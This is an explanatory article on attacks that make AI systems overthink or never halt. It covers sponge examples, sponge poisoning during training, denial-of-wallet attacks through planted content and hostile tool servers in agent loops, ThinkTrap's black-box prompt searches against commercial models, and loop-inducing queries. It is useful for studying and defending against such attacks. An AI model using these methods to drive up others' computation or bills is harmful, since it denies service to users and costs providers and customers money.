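# Resource exhaustion attacks that make AI systems overthink or never halt

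## How AI systems use computing power and who pays for it

Resource exhaustion attacks make an AI system do far more computation than its task needs. The answer may still be correct, but the extra computation causes delays, uses up electricity or money, and sometimes deprives other people on the same machines of service. These attacks affect availability, meaning whether people can use the system at a tolerable speed and price, whereas most research on hostile inputs concerns integrity, meaning whether the system's output is right. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) brings together the work on availability, which goes under half a dozen names, including latency attacks, sponge attacks and slowdown attacks, and covers both language models and the perception software of self-driving cars.

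Older attacks on availability mostly flood a website with traffic until it has no connections or bandwidth left, and defenders respond by limiting how many requests each sender can make. An attack on an AI system can instead use one well-formed request of normal size that causes the model to do a disproportionate amount of work. Filters that count requests or measure their length will often let it through. The closest parallel Gu and colleagues find in conventional software is an input chosen to push a text-matching pattern or a lookup table into its slowest case.

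### Writing until something stops it

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and providers charge by the token. At each step, the model processes the prompt and everything it has written so far, then produces the next token. It continues until it produces a stop token, which marks the end of the text, or until the software around it cuts the response off. Because the length of the response depends on what the model writes along the way, anyone who can influence the output can also change how much it costs.

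Developers can cap the number of tokens in each response, and every model has a context window, the largest number of input and output tokens combined that it can handle in one call. A response that "never halts" therefore stops, in practice, at whichever limit it reaches first, though it may be very long by then. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study of what agents cost to run, reports that the context windows of the newest models reach a million tokens.

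Reasoning models generate reasoning tokens as they work towards an answer. OpenAI says in its developer documentation that it hides these tokens from customers and bills them as output. Their number ranges from a few hundred to tens of thousands, depending on the problem. An explanation on the company's developer forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, gives the example of a model that uses 3,000 reasoning tokens and returns a 300-token answer. The customer pays for about 3,300 output tokens but sees only 300. OpenAI's models also use fewer reasoning tokens on simple tasks, which saves money on easy questions but means that an input that only seems hard costs more than one that doesn't.

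The cap on a response covers both reasoning and visible text. A model can reach the cap before it starts its answer, and the customer then pays for the input and reasoning but gets no answer. To avoid this, OpenAI recommends that developers who are starting out allow at least 25,000 tokens. But a cap high enough for legitimate hard problems is well above what an easy one needs, so an attacker can make a model reason much longer than necessary on an easy problem without reaching the cap.

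Long texts also take up memory. The system stores intermediate results for every token it has processed so that it does not have to recompute the whole text for each new token. This store, called the KV cache after the "keys" and "values" it holds, occupies working memory on the chip. It grows with every token, and the system must read through it to produce the next one. A provider normally serves many customers from the same chips, and their KV caches share the available memory, so one very long response can delay other customers' responses.

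### Agents read the same text again

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, such as a command to run or a web search. The program carries out the tool call, adds the result to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt to the model again. A single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. Here too, the stopping point depends on the model's output, which the tool results influence.

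The cost of a run is the sum over its model calls. In the form that Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, use for their study of attacks through tool output, with slightly different letters:

$$C = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( x_i\,p_{\text{in}} + y_i\,p_{\text{out}} \right)$$

Here *n* is the number of calls, *x* and *y* are the numbers of input and output tokens in each call, and the two *p*'s are the prices per token. An attacker can raise the total cost by increasing *x*, *y* or *n*.

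Output is the easier side to bound. If every response has a cap of *M* tokens, one response costs at most *M* output tokens and a run of *n* calls at most *nM*. Take Claude Opus 5.5, a model from the developer Anthropic, for which Park and colleagues paid $22 per million output tokens through Amazon's cloud. With a cap of 100,000 tokens, one response can cost no more than $2.20 in output, and a run of 100 calls no more than $220. The second figure means something only if a limit on the number of calls exists, and a cap on each response supplies none. (The bound also presumes an honest meter: in July 2026 a customer reported on OpenAI's forum, under the title *Gpt-5.6*, bills for several times more output than the cap allowed.)

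Input behaves differently, because each call sends the earlier text again. Suppose an agent makes ten calls, begins with a prompt of 5,000 tokens, and adds 2,000 tokens of new material after each call. The first call reads 5,000 tokens, the second 7,000, and the tenth 23,000. Together they read

$$10 \times 5{,}000 + \frac{10 \times 9}{2} \times 2{,}000 = 140{,}000$$

input tokens, although the final prompt holds only 23,000. On average the model has gone over each token about six times. In general, *n* calls that start from *P* tokens and grow by *T* read *nP* + *n*(*n* − 1)*T*/2. The second term grows with the square of the number of calls. At 100 calls the same agent reads 10.4 million tokens, which is 74 times as much for ten times the calls.

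Providers soften this with a discount. They keep the computation for the opening part of a prompt and charge less when the next prompt begins in exactly the same way. Park and colleagues accordingly split the input price into three: ordinary input, writing to the cache (a quarter more than ordinary input, in their price list) and reading from it (5 to 10% of ordinary input). For Opus 5.5 the three prices are $4.40, $5.50 and $0.22 per million tokens. Applied to the example, with every repeated token cached and output left out, they give:

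| Calls | Input tokens read | Cost without caching | Cost with caching | Share of the cached bill spent on re-reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 140,000 | $0.62 | $0.15 | 17% |
| 50 | 2,700,000 | $11.88 | $1.14 | 50% |
| 100 | 10,400,000 | $45.76 | $3.36 | 67% |

The discount removes most of the bill, but the bill still grows quadratically as a run gets longer. Bolin writes that cache hits make the cost of running the model linear instead of quadratic, which is true of the provider's computation. The customer still pays a small price for every old token on every call, and over a long run these charges exceed the rest of the bill. In recorded sessions, Park and colleagues found that re-reading made up 13 to 30% of the cost when the context was short and 53 to 73% when it was long. Their two collections of real users' sessions averaged 84 and 87 steps, so the bottom row of the table is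 not far from ordinary use. They also found that, at similar context sizes, runs with more tool calls cost between 1.6 and 26 times as much, so an agent can become expensive through many small steps even if it never writes a long text.

Agents can shorten their conversation history. Once a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. This reduces the input to each later call but doesn't limit the number of calls.

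AI agents can waste computing power even when no one is attacking them. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models from 2025 four times on each of 500 software-repair tasks. Input tokens were the main source of cost, even with caching. On average, the most expensive of the four runs used about twice as many tokens as the least expensive, and in extreme cases two runs on the same task differed by a factor of 30. Accuracy stopped improving beyond a moderate level of spending, and the expensive runs tended to open and edit the same files repeatedly. The agents generally spent more on tasks that no model could solve. The team's explanation is that agents have no reliable way to recognise a hopeless task and give up.

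This variation matters because researchers report attack results as amplification factors: resource use under attack divided by use on the same task without the attack. A factor of two may be within a coding agent's normal variation. Gu and colleagues want attacks compared with the median of a set of harmless inputs, matched for model, settings and hardware, because a single hand-picked baseline can produce almost any ratio. Researchers also use different denominators. Zhang and colleagues divide a session's total input by the input of its first call, which gives a factor of 28 for the harmless ten-call run above.

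### Denial of service and denial of wallet

A denial of service attack makes a system too slow or too busy to serve its legitimate users, while a denial of wallet attack drives up the bill of whoever pays for the computation while the service stays up. The second idea comes from cloud computing, where customers pay for the capacity they use and that capacity expands to meet demand. Because there is no outage, the victim may not notice the attack until the bill arrives.

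Who pays for the computation depends on the contract. A developer who runs an agent on a personal account with per-token billing pays directly for each wasted token. A shop that operates a chatbot on its website pays the model provider for what visitors make the chatbot write. Under a flat subscription or a free tier, the provider bears the cost of the extra computation, at least until the user's allowance runs out. *Chatter Attack* (2026), a study of prompts that lengthen output, similarly divides the harms between providers, who face server load, higher operating costs and delays for other customers, and legitimate users, who face charges far above what they expected.

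Zhang and colleagues point out that a budget for each session changes what an attack achieves. Without a budget, costs keep growing. With one, the wasted work uses up the money and the agent stops before finishing its task, so the attack causes a denial of service instead of an ever-larger bill. A cap is still better for most users because it limits the loss in advance, but an operator whose customers depend on the agent may disagree.

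AI services can also be overloaded without an attack. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model whose service broke down at launch because traffic was heavy and the computation needed for its reasoning had been underestimated. In a vehicle or a robot, the harm may instead be an answer that comes too late to act on. Whether extra computation does any damage there can't be judged from an amplification factor alone because, in Gu and colleagues' analysis, it depends on the surrounding system: how much spare time it has, whether a timeout already limits the delay, whether delays accumulate, and what the machine does when a result is late.

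### Where the attacker stands

Gu and colleagues list the routes attackers have used to trigger heavy computation, from typed prompts to printed patches in front of a camera. These routes reduce to four positions when the question is who pays and who could prevent the attacks.

The attacker may be a customer who sends requests to the system directly. This is self-defeating on an account billed per token, since the attacker pays for the output. The attack makes sense when somebody else pays (as with a free service, a public chatbot or a stolen account) or when the aim is to slow the service for others. *Chatter Attack* describes malicious users and business competitors as possible attackers. The seriousness of such an attack depends largely on how much the attacker must spend relative to the victim, but Gu and colleagues complain that most papers report only the victim's side.

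An attacker who plants material in a web page, document or code repository needs no account on the system that reads it. The extra computation happens later, when someone else's system takes in the material during legitimate work. The victim asked a reasonable question and has no reason to suspect an attack. Gu and colleagues' physical attacks also belong in this category, because a roadside pattern is content that a car's camera reads.

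A supplier of tools or skills operates inside the agent's loop. Agents get tools from tool servers, often through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). They also load skill files, which are instructions for a kind of task, often written by third parties. A tool server can respond repeatedly and adapt each answer to the last request, whereas a web page delivers its text once. The supplier need not be hostile from the start. Zhang and colleagues study a service that the operator configured long ago and whose replies an attacker now controls. Its name, address and description remain the same, and the attacker has neither the victim's account details nor access to the victim's computer. Vetting a tool at installation does not limit what it can later make the agent spend. A reseller who passes requests on to a model provider, another threat in *Chatter Attack*, is in much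 the same position.

Finally, the attacker may supply training data or a finished model. The weakness is then in the model before anyone uses it, and remains for every later user until someone retrains or replaces the model. Gu and colleagues also describe attacks that alter a model's stored numbers through faults in the memory hardware. These have a similar effect, but the attacker needs access to the machine instead of the supply chain.

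Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. With white-box access, an attacker can inspect the model's internals and calculate which inputs require a lot of computation. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs. Most early research uses white-box methods because the calculation is direct, but commercial models mostly allow only black-box access, so a white-box result alone is weak evidence about how vulnerable a commercial service is.

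### How the field classifies the problem

Security practitioners call this group of risks "Unbounded Consumption", after an entry in the list of ten leading risks for language-model applications from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* covers any application that lets users run excessive and uncontrolled inference (running a model to get output). It includes denial of service and denial of wallet, as well as copying a model through mass queries, which is theft and has little to do with exhaustion. It describes denial of wallet as an attack that relies on a high volume of operations, much like a traditional flood, and its remedies include limiting the number of requests from each source.

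OWASP (2026) released a new edition of the list on August 3, 2026, and the entry rose from tenth place to sixth, as LLM06:2026. The security company Invicti, which quotes the new text in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), reports that the entry now centres on attackers' ability to set off "disproportionately expensive computation at negligible cost to themselves". It lists reasoning models and chains of connected tools as multipliers. The entry no longer treats counting requests as enough, and it recommends controls that count tokens, spending caps, and switches that interrupt a runaway agent. This version is closer to the attacks that researchers describe. The higher rank reflects growing concern more than a count of attacks, because a vote among practitioners still carries three-quarters of the weight, although OWASP also checked its list against 7,714 recorded incidents.

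A survey by Zhang, Wang and colleagues classifies excess output by whether the extra text still serves the original task and whether the process is still heading towards a stop. In overthinking, the model stays on the subject and will finish by itself, after redundant reasoning or needless detail. In unbounded drift, neither the task nor the normal tendency to conclude reliably governs the output any longer. The result can be repeating loops, text that keeps extending itself, or exchanges whose output is fed back in as input. Length does not distinguish the two, since drift can produce a shorter response than overthinking. When one develops into the other, the survey classifies the case by whichever mechanism mainly keeps the output coming.

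Overthinking and drift are hardest to tell apart in agents, according to the survey, because computing use builds up across tool calls, memory and several models at once. An agent may take a sensible step each time and still make no progress. The distinction is still useful because it affects what a defender can look for. Drift often involves repetition, which software can detect. Overthinking resembles careful work on a difficult problem, and most of the methods in the survey for curbing it were designed to save money on ordinary questions rather than to counter attacks.

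## Sponge examples, inputs that make a neural network use more energy

Research on these attacks began before chatbots were in wide use. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) asked whether two inputs of the same size could make a neural network use very different amounts of energy, and whether an attacker could deliberately find inputs that increase energy use. They called such inputs sponge examples because they soak up energy and time. The team posted a first version of the paper in June 2020 and presented it at a European security conference in 2021.

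"Sponge Examples: Energy-Latency Attacks on Neural Networks" holds the input size constant, so a sponge example has no more characters or pixels than an ordinary input. The attack exploits the gap between average and worst-case energy use. Engineers design hardware for the average case, and a provider that knows the average can charge by the query instead of by the energy used.

### Skipped zeros and extra tokens

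One source of the gap is activation sparsity, the share of a network's activations that are zero. An activation is the number a neuron sends to the next layer. Most image networks use a function called ReLU, max(0, *x*), which turns every negative value into zero. Multiplying by zero adds nothing to the answer, so some specialised chips skip those multiplications and compress the zeros in memory traffic. Memory traffic uses more energy than multiplication. In the team's simulator, reading one number from main memory takes 1,950 picojoules, and a multiplication takes 3.7. An input that raises the density, the share of activations that are not zero, leaves the chip with fewer multiplications to skip and fewer zeros to compress.

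An attacker can at most cancel the energy a chip saves by skipping zeros. Let *r* be the energy the chip uses on ordinary inputs with skipping, divided by the energy it would use without skipping. The attack can then multiply energy use by at most 1/*r*. For ResNet-18, a common image classifier, *r* was 0.871 on ordinary photographs, so the limit is 1.15. DenseNet-161 benefited most from skipping among the seven classifiers in the study, and its limit was 1.41.

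The other source of extra energy use is the length of the input and output. A language model's tokeniser gives a familiar word one token and breaks an unfamiliar word into several. In one of the team's examples, a rare 16-letter word takes four tokens, and the same word with a single typing error takes seven. A translation model processes the whole input and its own output so far at every step, so more input tokens add computation to each step, and a longer output adds steps. The team describes the combined growth as quadratic. This growth has no bound like 1/*r* and is restricted only by any limit the software places on the output.

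### What the team measured

Shumailov and colleagues tested language models on an Intel processor, an Nvidia GeForce 1080 Ti graphics card and their simulated zero-skipping chip. They considered three attackers. One has white-box access, one has black-box access and can time the answers or measure the energy, and a "blind" one must reuse inputs found on another model. The table gives white-box results as multiples of the energy used on ordinary inputs. The language rows come from the graphics card and the image rows from the simulated chip.

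| Task | Input length (characters) | Random input | Sponge example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 50 | 1.86 | 2.06 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 50 | 1.95 | 2.16 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 50 | 13.50 | 26.64 |
| English to French | 15 | 2.72 | 4.32 |
| English to German (2018 model) | 15 | 1.36 | 30.81 |
| English to Russian | 15 | 2.76 | 26.43 |
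| Classifying images, ResNet-18 | fixed | 0.96 | 1.03 |
| Classifying images, DenseNet-161 | fixed | 0.99 | 1.02 |

The 2018 German model used 28 joules on an ordinary 15-character input and 875 on a sponge example. The image classifiers used 1 to 3% more energy on sponge examples than on photographs. The difference was too small to measure reliably on a graphics card. On an ordinary processor, one model used about 1.5% more energy on sponge examples, and the team needed at least a hundred measurements of each kind of input to confirm the difference.

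Image classifiers are hard to attack because they do nearly the same work for every picture. The software crops or scales each image to a fixed size, and the network passes it through a fixed series of layers to produce one label. Only the number of zeros among the values it computes varies. With text, both the number of tokens and the number of steps vary. Even random strings used a lot of energy, because a tokeniser finds few familiar words in them and splits them into many tokens, whereas random images used less energy than photographs.

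The size of the translation results probably also depends on the maximum output length. On the simulated chip, the energy used for the German and Russian sponge examples varied by less than 0.1 millijoules around averages near 48,000, while the energy used for ordinary inputs varied by hundreds around averages below 2,000. Outputs that all ran to the same maximum length would produce that pattern. If so, a factor of 25 or 30 partly reflects that limit, and a higher limit would have given a higher factor.

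Sponge examples were less effective when the attacker had no access to the target model. Examples made for one English–German translation model raised its energy use on the graphics card by a factor of 41, but they raised the energy use of three other translation models by factors of 1.8 to 2.8.

### The test on Microsoft's translator

The team also attacked a commercial service, Microsoft's Azure translator, without knowing its design. They sent inputs of 50 characters, one at a time, and searched for slower ones using only the response time. Ordinary text took about 1 millisecond on average. The slowest inputs in four runs took seconds, up to about 6, hence the 6,000-fold slowdown that later papers often quote. The translations ran to thousands of characters, and the service gave them confidence scores above 0.9.

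That factor compares the slowest response with a very small average. The team's own English–German model took 56 milliseconds to process an ordinary input on a graphics card, and 6 seconds is about 107 times that. The machines differ, so the second factor is no more correct than the first, but it shows how much the result can depend on the baseline. The team measured time, not energy. They inferred that energy use had also risen by a factor of thousands, which nobody outside Microsoft could check.

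The six-second result is more useful because a paying customer obtained it with legitimate, well-formed requests far below the service's limit of 10,000 characters. The experiments used around 200,000 queries to find such inputs, and inputs that had been slow sometimes became fast, possibly because Azure had stored the earlier answers. The researchers ran the test at night in the data centre's time zone, when servers are easier to cool and energy is cheaper. They reported the weakness to Microsoft, and together they then added sponge examples to a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by MITRE, an American non-profit.

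### A cut-off and its cost to users

Shumailov and colleagues proposed a simple defence. Before deploying a model, its operator measures the time or energy that ordinary inputs use and sets a cut-off. Any input that exceeds it gets an error message. This limits how much time or energy each request can use, which a limit on the number of requests doesn't do.

The English–Russian figures give an idea of how well an energy cut-off might work. Ordinary inputs used an average of 1,897 millijoules on the simulated chip, with a standard deviation of 607. A cut-off three standard deviations above that would be 3,719 millijoules, about twice the average, and would reduce the amplification factor from 25 to about 2. An attacker could still make the system use up to that much energy on each request.

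A cut-off would also block some legitimate inputs. A text full of technical terms, unusual names or misspellings also splits into many tokens, so its author would wait for the computation and then get an error. Raising the cut-off would prevent some of these errors but let an attacker use more energy on each input. The operator also has to base the cut-off on measurements from the machine that will run the model, because the team found that two similarly configured servers sometimes differed by a factor of up to ten in energy and delay. They thought a cut-off would often be enough to deal with battery drain. In a self-driving car, an error message is itself a failure, so they wanted such systems designed for the worst case, with a fallback such as slowing to a stop in the lane.

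### Plain images have the same effect

*Sparsity Turns Adversarial* (2020) independently described attacks on hardware that saves work by skipping zeros. It appeared in the same month as the first version of the sponge study. Neither paper explained why some images produce fewer zero activations than others. In *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024), Müller and Quiring noticed that the sponge images had large flat areas of one colour, as did the ordinary photographs that produced the fewest zeros.

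Their explanation follows an image through the first layers. A convolution compares small patches of the image with patterns that the network has learned. A flat patch matches hardly any of them, so the results cluster tightly around zero. Next, batch normalisation shifts and rescales the results by amounts that training has fixed. In each channel, a value *x* comes out positive when it exceeds the threshold

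$$\theta = \mu - \frac{\beta\sqrt{v+\epsilon}}{\gamma}$$

where *μ* and *v* are the mean and variance recorded during training, *β* and *γ* are learned numbers, and *ε* is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In common networks the threshold is more often negative than positive. A tight cluster around zero then lies wholly above it, and ReLU keeps every value. A detailed image gives widely spread results, many of which remain negative and become zeros.

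Nearly uniform images produce some of the densest activity, even though they lack the features that distinguish one kind of object from another. This contradicts a guess by the founding study's team, who suspected that random noise used little energy because it lacks those features. On ResNet-18, Müller and Quiring measured an average density of 0.592 for photographs, 0.495 for noise, 0.67 for images made with the founding study's two methods, and 0.710 for nearly uniform images. The older methods produced slightly higher density on some larger networks. They needed between 23 minutes and over two hours of computation per image, whereas a uniform image takes practically none. Images that produced dense activity in one model also did so in others, so an attacker would not need to know which model a device used.

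The attack thus took almost no effort, but its effect stayed small. The finding means that a camera pointed at the sky or into open water may produce an input that causes dense activations, even with no attacker present. Müller and Quiring tried to make use of the finding by retraining ResNet-18 on uniform pictures, which raised activation sparsity on such pictures by 4.5%.

*Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these methods and found that most differences were within a few per cent. Uniform images raised the estimated energy use of ResNet-18 by 2 to 3%, but lowered that of MobileNet, a network for phones, by about 1% on one of the two datasets. In three of the four combinations of model and dataset, the model used less energy on sponge images calculated from its internals than on ordinary images. Raising the density is therefore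 a weak way to attack an ordinary image classifier through its input.

### Building the waste into the model

An attacker who influences training can use sponge poisoning to make the model produce few zeros, whatever the input. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) considers a customer who pays someone else to train a model and checks only the accuracy of the result. The dishonest trainer rewards the network for correct answers and, on a small share of the training examples, for non-zero activations. Five per cent of the examples were enough for the attack to work, and a larger share made little difference.

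The team trained two kinds of image classifier on three datasets and used the zero-skipping simulator from the founding study. The attack had its largest effect on VGG16, a large older network, trained on photographs of faces. The energy ratio *r* rose from 0.627 to 0.984, so the chip's saving fell from 37% to under 2%. Energy use rose by a factor of 1.57, when the maximum possible was 1.59. Accuracy rose slightly, from 77.1 to 79.7%, so the customer's check would not have revealed the attack. The other stronger attacks raised energy use by 22 to 46%. Setting a maximum for energy use as well would help the customer little, because the trainer can stay just below it, and the normal ratio differs so much between models and datasets that a strict maximum is hard to choose.

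Cinà and colleagues then tried to repair the models by training them further with the reward reversed. On the face photographs, this lowered *r* to about 0.56, below that of the clean models, and reduced accuracy by about one percentage point or less. On traffic signs, VGG16's *r* only fell from 0.956 to 0.912, and its accuracy dropped by three points. Repair took as many rounds as training a new model, and shorter repairs left the model wasteful or less accurate. The customer had outsourced training because they couldn't afford it, so the team concluded that discarding the model would be cheaper. A company with its own computing power could retrain, however, if it noticed the problem.

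The size of the effect is uncertain. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, Cinà and colleagues report increases of 12 to 23%. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues found an increase of only 0.6% for the same model and dataset. Their clean model started from a ratio of 0.866, compared with 0.749 in the first study, which left less saving for the attack to remove but doesn't account for the whole difference. The attack's settings presumably matter a great deal.

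Other researchers have applied sponge poisoning to models meant for battery-powered devices. *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (2023) covers models on mobile hardware, and *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI* (2025) covers models that interpret sensor readings, with pruning (removing parts of the network that contribute little) as a defence. Another version uses a trigger, so it wastes energy only on inputs that carry a chosen mark and is harder to notice. In Brachemi Meftah and colleagues' tests, poisoned models used only 1 to 2% more energy on marked inputs than clean models used on ordinary ones with ResNet-18 or MobileNet on CIFAR-10, and up to 2.5% more with ResNet-18 on a larger dataset. Poisoned training data can increase energy use far more in a language model, whose output has no fixed length.

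### Networks that communicate in spikes

In a spiking neural network, neurons send brief pulses and otherwise stay silent. Chips built for these networks do almost no work without a pulse, which makes them attractive for battery-powered sensors but also makes their energy use depend closely on the input. Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026), in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, attacked three such networks, which recognised handwritten digits, spoken digits and hand gestures, assuming white-box access.

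Tailoring a disturbance to each input raised the number of synaptic operations (one pulse arriving at one connection) by factors of 1.5 for written digits, 1.6 for speech and 2.6 for gestures. The network gave the same answer as before in at least 98% of cases. For gestures, the estimated energy per input rose from 8.98 to 22.22 millijoules. But each gesture lasts 1.45 seconds, and preparing its disturbance took about four minutes on a data-centre graphics card, which is too slow to attack a live camera.

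An attacker could feasibly prepare one disturbance and add it to every input, perhaps with a light in the camera's view or a tampered sensor driver. Such a disturbance raised the number of operations by only 9 to 24% and lowered accuracy by 5.6 to 10.4 percentage points, which the owner might well notice. Raptis and Stratigopoulos regard this as the realistic threat and calculate that a device classifying one gesture per second would use an extra 70 joules a day. That is about 7 watt-hours a year, or roughly half the charge of a phone battery. The loss could matter for a sensor that has to run for years on a tiny battery, but hardly for anything that people recharge.

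The energy figures are estimates, calculated by multiplying the number of operations by 23.6 picojoules, the published energy use of one operation on Loihi 1, an experimental Intel chip. They leave out the power the chip uses when idle and for updating its neurons. Including these would lower the percentage increase if the attack left them unchanged.

### Later hardware and models

The original study used a graphics card from 2017, so its energy figures are out of date. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre card from 2020, can skip zero weights in a network when two in every four are zero. The weights stay the same whatever the user sends, so no input can undo that saving. According to Müller and Quiring, some phone chips skip zero activations, which vary with the input, and so remain open to the original attack.

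Energy use can depend on the data even when a chip skips no computations. In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022) multiplied matrices of the same size on an A100 and found that power varied by up to 67% depending on the numbers in them. They ran a standard benchmark and chose the numbers freely, but an attacker controls only a network's input, so the result doesn't measure how much a sponge example could increase energy use on an A100.

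Changes in the models matter more. Some newer image networks save computation by stopping early on easy pictures or dropping unimportant parts of an image, and researchers have built inputs that cancel these savings too. Object detectors have a clean-up step that slows down when a picture yields too many candidate objects, and later attacks on vehicle cameras exploit this. Many vision systems now also answer in text. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues point out that these systems share a weakness with language models, because the length of their answers isn't fixed, and that an attacker can adjust an image in much finer steps than a sentence. The small percentages from 2020 therefore can't be used to estimate how much energy an image can make a chatbot use.

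## Queries and training data that keep a language model writing

A language model's output has no fixed length, so a hostile query can waste far more computation than sponge images, which raised an image classifier's energy use by 1 to 3%. The attacker may also need only black-box access, which any paying customer has. In *ThinkTrap*, presented at the security conference NDSS in February 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used such access to attack eight language models.

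### What ThinkTrap did to commercial services

The team ran its queries in June and July 2025 through a service that forwards requests to many providers. The eight models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral's Magistral, an OpenAI reasoning model that the paper calls GPT-o4, DeepSeek-R1, a Microsoft version of DeepSeek-R1, and three smaller models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, whose count is a rough measure of a model's size). A program searched for 20-token prompts that produced long responses, guided only by the length of each response.

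Li and colleagues measured the effort in output tokens, which account for most of the attacker's costs. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Magistral, DeepSeek-R1 and the 8-billion-parameter model, a budget of 10,000 tokens was enough to find a prompt that produced more than 4,000 tokens. That budget covers two full-length responses or dozens of short ones. The other four models needed up to 100,000 tokens. A search took a few minutes at the lower budget and less than an hour at the higher one. At the prices of the time, a search cost about 2 cents for DeepSeek-R1, 10 cents for Gemini and 44 cents for the OpenAI model.

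The team cut off every response at 4,096 tokens, so nobody knows how long the responses would have become. That limit is low for a reasoning model. In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the problems from AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 18,136 tokens per problem. The commercial tests show that a very short prompt can produce the kind of response that a hard question produces anyway. They don't show that any of these services would have kept writing indefinitely, although the subtitle of the team's paper includes the phrase "infinite thinking".

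ThinkTrap did better than the other methods the team tested, which included hard open-ended questions and the original sponge technique. The one exception was the smallest model, Llama 3.2, where the sponge technique produced longer responses at very low budgets. ThinkTrap failed on many early models such as Llama 2, apparently because they couldn't write long responses.

An attacker has to search for new prompts for most models. Li and colleagues made prompts for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had retrained. These prompts produced fewer than 800 tokens on four other Llama models and also mostly failed on four unrelated models, including Gemini 2.0. But they often worked on models of other designs and sizes that had been through the same retraining, with examples from DeepSeek-R1. Li and colleagues conclude that the weakness comes from the retraining and has little to do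 with the model's architecture. One prompt could then work on a group of models with the same training data, while a provider that trains on its own data would at least force the attacker to start again.

### Why a model may fail to stop

At every step a language model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability, and the stop token is one of them. Suppose the stop token's probability were the same at every step, *q*, and the software cut the response off at *B* tokens. The average length would be

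$$\frac{1-(1-q)^{B}}{q}$$

With a cap of 16,384 tokens, a constant stop probability of 1 in 500 at each token gives an average response of 500 tokens, and 1 in 10,000 gives about 8,060. *Chatter Attack* uses the formula behind these averages to prove that a lower ceiling on the stop probability guarantees a longer average response. In a real response, the probability is close to zero in the middle of a sentence and rises when the answer looks complete. An attack can lower the probability directly or keep the text from ever looking complete.

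Repetition can keep a language model writing, and each repetition makes another more likely. Zhang and colleagues' survey of resource consumption threats reviews research on how this happens inside a model. Some of the model's attention heads, the parts that draw on earlier text, are induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current words and promotes whatever followed them there. This is useful when a model has to reuse a name or continue a list, but in text that already repeats, it promotes another repetition. Researchers have also found repetition neurons, which detect recurring patterns in the middle layers and strengthen the copying in the higher layers. Causal tests suggest that these neurons often act on signals from the induction heads.

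Once a model has repeated a sentence, the probability of it repeating the sentence again rises quickly. Another study in the survey describes repetition as a fallback that models use when they can't find a plausible continuation. Some researchers have tried to train models to repeat less, for instance by excluding from the training objective any tokens that an induction head could have predicted. Most of this work concerns text-only models that don't reason at length. Zhang and colleagues find much less evidence about overthinking, because a model that keeps reasoning about its task is behaving almost normally, so it is hard to say where the fault begins.

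### Loops that a reader would notice

Hammouri, Derya and Sunar (2024), in *Non-Halting Queries*, worked out when a loop becomes permanent. They assume that the model sees only the latest *w* tokens and runs at a temperature of zero, at which the software always picks the most probable token, so the same input always leads to the same next token. Suppose the output begins with *b* tokens of other text and then repeats a cycle of *c* tokens. The model will never stop if and only if the cycle is still running after *w* + *b* + *c* tokens. By then the query and the first *b* tokens have dropped out of view, so the model sees only the cycle. It has already produced the next token once at each point in the cycle, and the same input must produce the same token again.

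At higher temperatures the software picks tokens partly at random, and the proof no longer applies. A stop token with any chance of being picked would eventually appear, but many services discard improbable tokens before picking, which can remove the stop token altogether. Hammouri and colleagues found that GPT-4o, once in a loop, gave the next repeated token a probability close to 1. In one experiment at a temperature of 1, the loop began in about four runs out of ten. It then continued even when the team allowed more than 250,000 tokens, around 30 times the model's context window.

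The team tested 100 queries on each of five models at temperature zero. They counted a query as successful if it sent the model into a loop.

| Model | Successful queries out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97 |
| GPT-4o | 97 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19 |

Sending the commercial models into loops required only a customer's access. OpenAI's interface cut GPT-4o off at 4,096 tokens, but the proof that a loop is permanent requires it to outlast the model's 128,000-token context window. The loops on commercial services therefore looked permanent but did not meet the proof's condition. All five models date from 2024, and the study gives mixed evidence on whether newer models resist better. GPT-4o was easier to send into a loop than the older GPT-4, but an experimental late version of Gemini 1.5 Pro resisted more than the standard one.

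Inputs that cause loops seem to be common. The team used the internals of Llama 3.1 8B to generate 10,000 three-token inputs meant to make the model repeat a token twice, and 1,512 of them caused a loop. They also report that loops "naturally occur" in systems that look up documents before answering. They built 20 such systems from company emails and two small models, and about 0.1% of their nonsense questions caused a loop. This is weak evidence about ordinary use, because the questions came with much the same instruction as the deliberate attack.

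Output of this kind is easy to recognise because it repeats the same few words. A limit on output length ends any such loop, and software that looks for repetition can end it sooner. The team told OpenAI, Google and Meta about its early results. OpenAI didn't reply, and the other two said they knew of the problem. A public chat site that had returned a server error under the attack was cutting the repeated text short within a week.

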